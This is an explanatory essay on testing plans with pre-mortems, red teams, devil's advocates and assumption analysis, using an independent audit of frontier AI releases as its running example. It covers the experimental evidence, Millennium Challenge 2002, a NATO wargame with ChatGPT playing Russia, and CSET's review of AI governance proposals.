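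Armbruster and colleagues repeat Klein's mistaken sentence word for word in their guide. Their own example also shows why a count of possible failures isn't worth much. A Kansas council planning training for public health workers listed 32 possible failures. Some are thoughtful, such as a budget windfall making partners less willing to collaborate. Others, such as "poor planning" and "lack of foresight", would fit any failed project. The list includes both a missed opportunity to use technology and the overuse of technology.

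In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner (1992) did examine quality, though their participants imagined success rather than failure. They recruited 64 managers, professionals and business-school teachers with an average of 20 years' experience, and each wrote strategic plans for two small computer companies. Participants looked ahead for one company, and for the other they imagined a future in which it had succeeded and worked out how it got there. Looking back produced an average of 15.0 planning statements, 11% more than the 13.5 from looking ahead.

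Two retired planning executives then rated the plans on 18 questions, and the ratings did not differ significantly on any of them. According to the abstract, the backward-looking plans "were rated higher overall", which seems to refer to a separate exercise in which the judges gave points to each statement. Those plans earned more points in total but no more per statement, so the advantage came from having more statements. The judges agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.35), so a real difference in quality would have been hard to detect.

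Rollier and Turner also asked people for conditions to monitor, which are much like the signposts of assumption-based planning. Looking back made no difference to the number of conditions people listed (2.5 against 2.6). Rollier and Turner suspect that thinking of something to watch makes people look forward again, which undoes the effect of looking back. A team that wants signposts from a pre-mortem should probably ask for them separately.

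Asking people directly for the worst case is a better comparison for the pre-mortem than asking them to look ahead, since it also makes them think about failure. A master's student of Elizabeth Veinott, a psychologist at Michigan Technological University who has run many of the pre-mortem experiments, compared the pre-mortem with the worst-case question. In one laboratory study, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons did not differ significantly between the methods. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both studies, so a team with enough time might gain from using both.

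The strongest evidence on quality comes from Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), and a related 2016 article. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Each team learned either the pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

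*The premortem* reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against the nasty surprises that had actually occurred, and the pre-mortem teams had identified more of them. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether people "correctly identify" reasons, and the result favours Klein.

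This is still one experiment with a modest sample. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. According to the dissertation's abstract, the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests it wasn't superior in all of them. Observers also counted how often people offered different perspectives or criticised ideas, and the researchers credit the pre-mortem with drawing out differing views. That fits the safe-dissent explanation, though people who had just met for an exercise had less to lose by speaking up than colleagues would.

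### What falling confidence means

Several experiments measure confidence instead of reasons. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

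In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar fall in confidence with a much simpler plan, which gave students five days to change their email passwords after a security breach. Among 53 students, those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between those who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in groups, as the certainty explanation predicts. But 43 people are too few to rule out a difference, and few students would be afraid to criticise a password policy in front of their classmates.

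Lowering people's confidence is an improvement only if they were too confident. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* describes experiments on general-knowledge questions in which people either considered why another answer might be right or listed what they didn't know. Considering another answer lowered confidence equally on topics where people were overconfident and topics where they were underconfident, while listing unknowns lowered it only where it had been too high. The experiments didn't test pre-mortems, but a pre-mortem resembles considering another answer, because it makes people look for reasons against a plan however good the plan is.

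Another reason for suspicion is that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even if the person has learned nothing about it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

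Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. He concluded that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind. So part of any drop in confidence after a pre-mortem may come from picturing the failure rather than from the reasons on the list.

A pre-mortem can still find flaws. The algorithm in Klein's air-campaign story would have taken hours to run on the laptops in the field whatever anyone thought of the project's chances. But the team has less reason to trust any probability it writes down afterwards. If planners gave the audit goal a 30% chance of failing, then 50% after an hour of imagining its failure, nobody could tell from those two numbers how much of the increase was justified.

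Some versions of the exercise nonetheless ask for such judgments. Armbruster and colleagues have the team assign a probability to each possible reason. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) adapt the method for national security plans and have participants assess which failures are "at all likely". *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) links the pre-mortem to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once you know that it happened, but still recommends it as an aid to "a more accurate estimate of the true risk". The estimate would become more accurate if the exercise lowered people's confidence by about as much as they were overconfident, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

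Klein's instruction to write down every reason for failure could instead reassure some people. Some psychologists have proposed that people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how hard it felt to think of reasons for it. On this view, someone who easily lists three ways to fail will expect failure, but someone who struggles to list twelve may decide that failure is unlikely.

A planning team can avoid most of the trouble by recording its estimates before the pre-mortem and asking somebody who wasn't in the room to rank the reasons for failure afterwards. The same caution applies to readers of a vivid scenario about AI going wrong.

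### Do people do anything about it?

A good list is useful only if it changes the plan. The most encouraging result comes from another experiment by Veinott's master's student, in which 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a pre-mortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. Unlike most participants in the other experiments, the cadets had to act on their plans. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less fixated, and they took no longer to plan or to carry out the task.

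In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through year-long game projects. In early pre-mortems, the teams found an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to mitigate them. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as having too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no comparison group without a pre-mortem, so it can't show whether pre-mortems improved the teams' results. It does show that teams sometimes identified a problem and left it in the plan, perhaps because cutting levels meant giving up something they wanted to make.

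The largest trials of pre-mortems are also the most critical of them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. They predicted basketball playoffs (937 participants) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves health goals (615) or solved anagrams (85). The pre-mortem groups imagined doing badly and gave at least two reasons. Depending on the study, the comparison groups imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything.

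As in the earlier work, the pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed more of their imagined failure on causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues also gave participants a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, and those who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take it.

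This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the pre-mortem for personal goals, but it applies less clearly to plans. A basketball fan has no control over the playoffs, so "bad luck" is a fair explanation as well as a comfortable one. Planners can also benefit from hearing about outside causes. In one of Klein's examples, a billion-dollar sustainability project had "failed" because the chief executive retired and interest waned. Planners can't prevent a retirement, but they can win the support of other executives beforehand. The danger for the audit goal is that a team lists hostile courts and fickle voters but never mentions that its own draft was vague. A leader could guard against that by asking everyone for at least one reason that was the team's own fault.

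The participants also worked individually, on outcomes that mattered mainly to themselves, so the trials don't test whether a pre-mortem gets a silent colleague to speak. Most of the evidence on that question is testimony. Miller, who led outside reviews of US military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, writes in an article for the Atlantic Council that in a couple of dozen reviews, his team and the sponsors always learned something new from the pre-mortem. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and credited the technique with greatly improving the teams' ability to identify risks. Learning "something new" is an easy standard to meet, and both reports come from people who had chosen to use the method.

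Language models may make it easy to list many reasons a plan could fail. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with GPT-4's, which they describe as a first step. Newer models can presumably produce better lists than GPT-4 could. But a model can't supply a fact known only to someone who is keeping quiet, like the faster shortcut in Klein's air-campaign story.

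### From torpedoes to AI policy

None of these experiments involved anything like a ten-year plan for governing a new technology. The torpedo teams had 45 minutes, and the game projects ran for a year. Armbruster and colleagues recommend the method for projects with a very clear scope, a defined goal and a specific time frame, but many AI strategy goals have none of these.

The participants could also draw on experience. Engineers have seen upgrades go wrong, and students know what happens when a university tells everyone to change their passwords. Klein thinks the reasons come from each person's own experiences and "scars". Nobody has experience of a failed national system of frontier AI audits. People can borrow from financial auditing or aviation, but their list will then tend to miss the failures that AI doesn't share with those fields.

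The other large difference is that an AI policy has opponents, who can respond to an improved plan in a way that a torpedo fuse cannot. If the drafters of the audit law define a release as access for more than 10,000 outside users, a company can offer its model to 9,999, or sell it to a single partner with a million customers. A pre-mortem can catch the first loophole, but it has no step in which someone looks for a way around the fix. The people who know the most loopholes may work for the companies that would use them, and making dissent safe gives them no reason to share what they know.

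## Red teams and devil's advocates: the procedure and the experiments

A red team looks for a way round the plan, the planners close the gap, and the red team looks for a way round the new version. A pre-mortem leaves out these steps. Red teaming takes longer, and it needs people who are willing to annoy their colleagues by finding fault with their plan.

The smallest red team is a single devil's advocate. Pope Sixtus V introduced the role in 1587 so that someone would argue against each candidate for sainthood. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends giving the job to someone who had little part in writing the plan, and passing it to a different person each time. It also warns against treating the exercise as a formality. If nobody takes the objections seriously, the planners may become more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

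### Setting up the team

In the Ministry's procedure, a formal red team starts with a sponsor, who sets the question and gives the team authority to pursue it. The wording of the question matters because a team asked "Is this a good audit law?" may be tempted to write a general essay, while a team asked "How could a company obey this law and still release a dangerous model?" can look for specific loopholes.

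The Ministry would rather form a team for each project than keep a standing one. It considers six members ideal and four to eight workable, because smaller teams run short of ideas and some members of larger teams stop contributing. Some members should know the subject well, and others should be good analytical thinkers who don't know it at all. For the audit goal, the team might include an engineer who has prepared a model for launch and a tax inspector who knows nothing about AI but a lot about how companies treat rules.

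The team also needs independence, or the head of planning can soften its criticism before anyone else reads it. Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes a 2016 US doctrine note, under which red teams should be separate from the intelligence staff "organizationally, physically, and intellectually". Different people should approve the two groups' reports, even when both study the same problem. The British office that Modern Civil Service describes gives its advice directly to the Defence Secretary.

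Independent critics still need the plan and the information behind it, and the team leader has to make sure they get both. They may begin by checking whether the planners quoted their sources fairly and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They can then mark each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. This is close to the start of assumption-based planning, except that the critics assess the assumptions instead of the planners.

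The team reports in writing, in person or both, and the planners then have to respond. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes what can happen when they don't have to. Gerber served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, when the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the alternatives, but nobody had ordered contingency plans for them, and no rule required the planners to present the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

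Gerber was a member of the team, and her two examples are challenges that events later supported. She doesn't mention any that turned out to be mistaken, and a team that questions everything will sometimes be right. Still, her remedy would be useful whatever the team's record. She wants red teams' findings to go routinely to commanders, and planners to write down why they reject any of them. She takes the idea from a 2015 directive that makes US intelligence analysts do something similar with alternative explanations. If the planners of an audit law rejected a finding because "we have no legal power over internal use", a minister could question that reason, which wouldn't be possible if they had only written "noted".

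### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military held its largest joint experiment up to that point. It was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for fighting wars. More than 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations, through live manoeuvres and computer simulation, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports that the exercise cost $250 million and that the simulated US naval force lost in ten minutes.

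The red commander, retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, explained what happened in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side (blue) had moved major forces into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He knew that blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfield towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights.

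A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare went through the results and judged that blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The exercise's controllers recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them of either kind. Van Riper reports that they worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (JTF means joint task force.)

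Two days after the attack, the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers had red's air defences switch on their radars so that blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn the systems off if that didn't work. When blue couldn't assemble enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue failed to find the red general, so the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

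The controllers had some good reasons to bring back the simulated ships and continue. The simulation was tied to real troops and aircraft with fixed schedules, and ending it early could have wasted the time of thousands of people. But it is a mistake to treat the later results as though red had been free to win. Van Riper objected, for example, to any conclusion about missile defence, because blue had fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

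U.S. Joint Forces Command nevertheless called the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Its analysis plan had defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not abandoning it. Just Security writes that Van Riper's critique received no response. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

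Van Riper's report gives only one side, but it is careful. He rated how much each restriction affected the experiment, and called several of them minor. After a flaw in the simulation was discovered, he included a recount in which one more cruiser survived. He also conceded that the designers might have made the red force too strong from the start. The report shows only that the later part of the exercise was a poor test of rapid decisive operations, not that the concept was bad. A sponsor can avoid the same problem by deciding beforehand which results would change the plan, and by keeping a separate record of what happened before any restart.

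### Playing the audit goal's opponents

Red could tell from blue's ultimatum when to attack. The audit goal has the same weakness, because a rule that starts in 2028 gives every developer a reason to release its next model in 2027. This problem appears in neither the table of assumptions nor the invented pre-mortem, but it becomes fairly obvious when someone has to play a developer planning a launch.

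The following moves are invented. Each player gets a motive, and then a second turn after the planners have tried to fix the problem.

| Player | Motive | First move | Planners' fix | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reach customers before its competitors do | Releases an unfinished model in December 2027 and calls every later version an update | Require an examination of any model still on sale in 2028 | Sells the model's finished work instead of access to it, so that its lawyers can deny having released anything |
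| Auditor | Keep its clients | Agrees on a short checklist with the developer and tests nothing else | Have the regulator assign auditors | Adds so many caveats that nobody can blame it for the report or act on it |
| Rival state | Obtain models without paying to develop them | Breaks into an audit firm that has access to several developers' unreleased models | Make auditors work only on developers' premises | Gets an agent a job at an audit firm that is desperate for staff |
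| Hostile regulator | Show that the law doesn't work | Accredits two audit firms and blames the law for the queue | Set a minimum number of firms | Accredits dozens of incompetent ones |

The worst problem comes from combining two rows. If the regulator assigns auditors, developers can't pick lenient ones, but a hostile regulator can send the weakest auditor to the company it favours and the slowest to the company it dislikes.

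The exercise shows that these moves are possible, but not that anyone would make them. A developer worried about lawsuits might want a demanding audit, and a red team that assumes every company will cheat could burden the honest ones with unnecessary rules. The planners still have to judge which moves are worth blocking.

Role-play can also leave a plan's premises untested. Gerber points out that a plan can do well in a wargame even if it depends on a false assumption, because the players attack how the plan works and not the reasoning behind it. Four players could spend a day on loopholes without asking whether auditors can recognise a dangerous model, so a critic who isn't playing a role needs to ask that.

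### Does assigned dissent improve decisions?

Real red teams rarely have a comparison group. Experiments on devil's advocates do, though they involve much smaller decisions.

The classic experiments compare three ways for a group to reach a decision. In the consensus method, members discuss the problem until they agree. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise a proposal and the others revise it. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups build rival proposals on opposing assumptions and then debate them. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared all three in a 1986 laboratory study. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work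 together again, so the other two methods have a real drawback if the same people have to carry out the plan.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation. Groups that used either form of conflict produced significantly better recommendations than their members did individually, on average, so the conflict seems to have helped them use what individuals already knew. An experiment that Roberto (2012) describes on his blog is consistent with this. He and two colleagues gave groups a mystery to solve and, in some groups, asked one member to question assumptions and probe the others' thinking. Those groups did much better than the groups without a devil's advocate.

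Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone, while the case for dialectical inquiry was less clear. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research. It found that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, whose careers were not at risk if they criticised a plan, while the field studies used practising managers, with leaders in the room. Fjermestad thinks leadership is the missing factor in the experiments.

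A devil's advocate is probably better than no dissent at all, but seems less effective than someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated people to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result with more experienced participants. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they disagreed. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favourite option.

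One reason may be that appointed critics don't try very hard. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, argues that devil's advocates have little to gain by pressing their case and often let the majority refute them. People who know that a colleague is only playing a part can also ignore an argument that would worry them if they thought the colleague meant it.

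A sponsor can't order anyone to be sincere but can choose critics who already have doubts, and a pre-mortem might help find them. If one member of the drafting team keeps raising the danger from unreleased models, that person will probably criticize the audit goal better than a colleague who has to invent an objection.

### The record of structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies teach devil's advocacy and red-team analysis as "structured analytic techniques", a family that also includes checks of key assumptions and matrices that compare evidence with rival hypotheses. Agencies have used these techniques long enough that one might expect good evidence on whether they work.

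There is little evidence on how well structured analytic techniques, which include red teaming and devil's advocacy, work in intelligence analysis. In a 2016 review for RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the US intelligence community didn't systematically evaluate the techniques, even though analysts were using them more. In their own pilot study, intelligence publications that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than those that didn't. Breadth is useful in a search for flaws, but it doesn't show that the analysis was more accurate. The comparison also can't rule out that more thorough analysts, or analysts with more time, chose to use the techniques. Artner and colleagues recommended controlled experiments.

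Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock were harsher in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). They argued that the techniques push against a bias in only one direction. A technique that reduces overconfidence can therefore overshoot and leave people underconfident, and agencies have no measure for detecting this. They also criticized breaking a judgment into parts, such as the cells of a matrix. Supporters assume that this makes judgments more consistent, but nobody had tested this, and every extra cell is another chance to be inconsistent.

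Pre-mortems have the same problem with confidence. For a red team, this problem matters most when the sponsor has to decide whether to drop the law, because the team will find faults even in a good plan. The sponsor could ask the same team to review the rival plan, or the option of doing nothing, and compare the two reports.

The second complaint is a good reason to distrust tables of scores. If six people each rate twelve weaknesses from one to five, the total of their scores may look more precise than any of the judgments behind it. A plain description of the three worst weaknesses would be easier to check.

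### Who should be on the team

A red team from the planners' own circle will understand the plan but may share the planners' blind spots. AI policy is a small field, and the people who draft an audit law may well have worked at the same institutes and read the same papers as the people they invite to criticise it. If they all assume that danger begins when a model is released, adding more of them to the red team will not make it more likely to question that assumption.

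Outsiders bring different problems. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that planners may resent them, that they may not know enough to comment, and that an unscrupulous sponsor can use them for a "hatchet job". Some outsiders also want the plan to fail. Opponents of a law, such as those who attacked California's SB 1047, have good reason to look for its faults but little reason to suggest repairs. The faults they report can be real, but lobbyists may exaggerate them and keep quiet about loopholes their clients hope to use.

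The Ministry's mix of specialists and intelligent newcomers is one remedy. *Creating contrarian teams* suggests another: assigning roles to experts with different knowledge, so that each has something to contribute. For the audit goal, a former auditor could explain how clients put pressure on audit firms, and a security specialist could explain how a foreign state would steal a model. Members could also declare what they stand to gain or lose. The planners could correct misreadings of the plan before the report is final, as long as they can't edit the report's conclusions.

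Some organisations have moved away from separate teams. The Ministry now encourages everyone to adopt a "red team mindset" and use quick techniques every day, because formal teams take time and money that departments often lack. The US Army closed its red-team school in 2021. Gerber would have all military planners learn to test assumptions, put permanent teams only at commands that plan continuously for high-stakes conflicts, and give other commands outside reviews. Wider training is cheap and probably worthwhile, but it leaves people criticising their own plans, which the Ministry says takes "tricky mental gymnastics".

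### AI models as opponents

AI models could make red teams much cheaper. The best-documented trial of the idea is a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025, in which 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The institute gave the model a list of Russian priorities, weights for the influence of different Russian institutions, and a penalty for escalation. Each turn, the model had to produce a single national decision.

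The AI was a capable opponent in some ways. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. A red team is meant to find moves that divide a coalition, and this response split the NATO side between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

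It also made mistakes. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Four outside specialists on Russia reviewed its play, and the feedback was that it was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk, and the government it played had no corruption or confusion. Participants also noticed that it kept up the pressure in much the same way whatever NATO did.

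Some of these faults came from the people who wrote the instructions. The instructions penalized escalation, so the AI's restraint is weak evidence of how it would play without that penalty. They also gave weights to two Russian intelligence services but omitted the GRU, the military one. Wolfe suggests this may be why the AI made too little use of aggressive, deniable operations. Replacing the human players with a model didn't remove the problem of shared blind spots, because the model picked up some of them from its designers.

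The exercise had no human red team for comparison, and success meant that experts found the behaviour plausible. Wolfe acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such behaviour is accurate. The game used ChatGPT 4.0. Current models are far more capable and may well avoid the factual errors, but they won't necessarily play a badly described opponent more faithfully. Wolfe recommends giving the AI a clear objective and a profile of the leader it represents, and making it record which alternatives it rejected and why.

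For the audit goal, a planner could have a model play the developer a hundred times in an afternoon and collect the loopholes it finds. But a hundred runs of one model are less independent than a hundred people, and if the planners used the same model to draft the law, it may overlook the same things both times. Gerber expects AI used in military planning to build in hidden biases and give confident answers that rest on untested assumptions. The companies that sell the strongest models would also have to obey the audit law, which is a reason to try models from several of them. Somebody who knows the subject should then check the results, as the Latvian attaché did.

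## Studies of the assumptions in published AI governance proposals

A red team needs a sponsor and some cooperation from the planners. Anyone can read a published proposal, though, and work out what would have to be true for it to succeed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has done this systematically for AI. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five American proposals without judging which was best:

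- OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk (October 2023): the company's account of how it governs its own models.
- Zero Trust AI Governance (August 2023): a plan from the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups to enforce existing laws and make AI companies prove that they comply.
- Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety (2023): a preprint by 24 scholars who favour safety standards, disclosures to regulators and licences.
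- SB 1047 (2024): a much-disputed California safety bill, which the governor vetoed.
- Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks (April 2024): a short outline by four US senators, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The researchers wanted concrete recommendations from different kinds of organisation, and they warn that none of the five represents its whole sector. They finished their draft before California passed its current frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025.

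### From four questions to a list of assumptions

For each proposal, Narayanan and colleagues ask why its authors want to govern AI, what they would govern, who would govern it, and how. They then combine the answers to identify the proposal's assumptions. Combining *who* with *how* gives the assumption that anyone assigned a job exists and can do it, and combining *how* with *why* gives the assumption that the tools serve the purpose.

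This works quite well on the example goal of an independent audit before every frontier release. The *why* is to keep dangerous models away from the public, the *who* is an independent auditor, and the *how* is an examination. Connecting *who* with *how* gives the assumption that capable auditors exist, which is already in the earlier table. Connecting *how* with *why* gives the assumption that an examination can reveal whether a model is dangerous. The table omitted this second assumption, and a red team focused on loopholes might miss it too, but a critic can find it just by filling in the boxes.

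Narayanan and colleagues did not examine timing, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which things should happen. They also word every assumption in the present tense, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether a proposal's authors thought a condition already held or expected it to hold later. The difference matters a lot for auditing, because "A capable auditing industry exists" could be false today and true in 2028, and a law whose audits start in 2028 only needs it to be true by then.

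### What the proposals have in common

| What the proposals depend on | Number of proposals |
|---|---|
| Standards or frameworks for safety and risk management | 5 |
| Information sharing among developers, users and government | 5 |
| Disclosures by companies about AI development | 5 |
| Enough government talent for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 |
| Third-party auditors with the capacity and access to do the work | 4 |
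| Developers who can turn general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Ways to make companies comply | 4 |
| Ways to monitor AI's effects | 4 |
| Spotting and tracking frontier risks before they cause harm | 4 |
| Frameworks for reporting incidents | 3 |
| Preventing model theft; watermarking; tracing harms to a model; monitoring computing power | 2 or 3 each |
| The ability to shut a model down completely | 1 (SB 1047) |

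The proposals mostly agree about people and procedures but agree little about which techniques work. Theft prevention appears in OpenAI's proposal, SB 1047 and the senators' framework, but not in the other two. Only SB 1047 depends on a kill switch, which assumes that developers can shut down a model fully and that computing providers can cut off a customer. Only OpenAI's proposal places most of its safeguards at deployment.

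Some of the proposals counted as sharing an assumption differ in what they assume. All five count as depending on company disclosures, but OpenAI's proposal is to publish documentation about a model and tell other AI companies about weaknesses, while SB 1047 would have required developers to send their safety protocols and audit reports to the state's attorney general. The proposals also give auditors different jobs. Zero Trust AI Governance gives them full access to data and has them keep monitoring a system after release. Under SB 1047, they would have checked that a developer had obeyed the law, and in the scholars' preprint they test models for dangerous capabilities. A firm that could do one of these jobs might do the other two badly.

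A blank in the researchers' tables means only that a proposal doesn't explicitly address something. The scholars' preprint has a blank for preventing theft, which might mean that the scholars thought theft unimportant, or important but far from being solved. Either way, they want the government to license dangerous models, which does little good if somebody steals one and runs it without a licence. So a plan can depend on an assumption that its authors never mention. The assumptions that mattered most in RAND's Army study were implicit in this way, and a count of what proposals address will tend to miss them.

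### How the study differs from RAND's method

Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles assumption-based planning. They describe assumption-based planning as a way to generate a plan or inform an organisation's planning, whereas they examine the assumptions in existing proposals. This distinction isn't quite right, since Dewar's method also needs an existing plan. The confusion may come from a footnote that cites Dewar's book alongside a 2013 computer science paper of the same name, which is about generating plans from incomplete knowledge.

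More importantly, CSET's study stops after listing the assumptions. The remaining steps in RAND's method are to rank the assumptions, monitor them and prepare in case they fail.

CSET's researchers define an assumption as a condition that must be true for the proposal to be effective. Every entry on their list is essential by that definition, but the entries vary enormously in importance, which a table of coloured cells doesn't show. If watermarks turned out to be useless, OpenAI would lose one of three tools for handling its models' outputs, which is one of six areas its proposal covers. If nobody could audit a frontier developer, SB 1047's audit requirement would have been meaningless.

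Many entries also restate recommendations as beliefs. SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers, so the list includes the assumption that whistleblower protections are necessary. Dewar's team would have asked what such protections imply about the world. They imply that employees notice dangers and will risk their careers to report them if the law protects them. Somebody could check whether this is true.

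Narayanan and colleagues don't systematically ask what could make each assumption fail, although one already had. OpenAI's proposal assigned work on aligning very capable AI to the company's Superalignment team, which had disbanded by May 2024, about seven months after the proposal came out. The researchers mention the disbanding, but their tables omit the assumption that a company will keep its own safety teams, which is load-bearing for any plan that trusts a company to govern itself.

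An appendix comes closer to RAND's approach. In it, the researchers sort assumptions into facts, capacities, mechanisms and values, and note that some depend on others. For example, wanting the government to oversee AI makes sense only if the government has the resources to do it. The researchers recommend looking for sets of assumptions that must hold together, the combination problem that Dewar's team mostly set aside, but they leave that work outside the scope of their report.

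### Carrying one assumption through the missing steps

The assumption about the supply of auditors is worth examining further because Illinois has since set a start date for audits of large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. They cover a developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law.

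The assumption that auditors will be available is clearly load-bearing for the audit requirement, but less so for the law as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists several other duties that developers could perform without auditors, including publishing safety practices and reporting serious incidents. The example goal depends on the assumption far more than the law does, because without auditors nobody could release a frontier model.

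NetChoice, a trade association, makes the bluntest case that the bill's audit requirement rests on a vulnerable assumption. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) points out that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. Nobody licenses the auditors either, yet companies face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice wanted the audit provisions removed, so it had an incentive to exaggerate their problems.

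But people who want audits describe a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for working with outside assessors "nascent", and write that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If he is right, auditors need many of the same scarce specialists as developers. Since both camps agree on the gap, it is probably real. The two camps disagree about whether it will close in time.

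*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the prospect of compulsory audits should itself encourage people to develop the necessary expertise and standards, and that the law takes effect a year before the audits begin. The audit is also fairly modest, since an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards are adequate.

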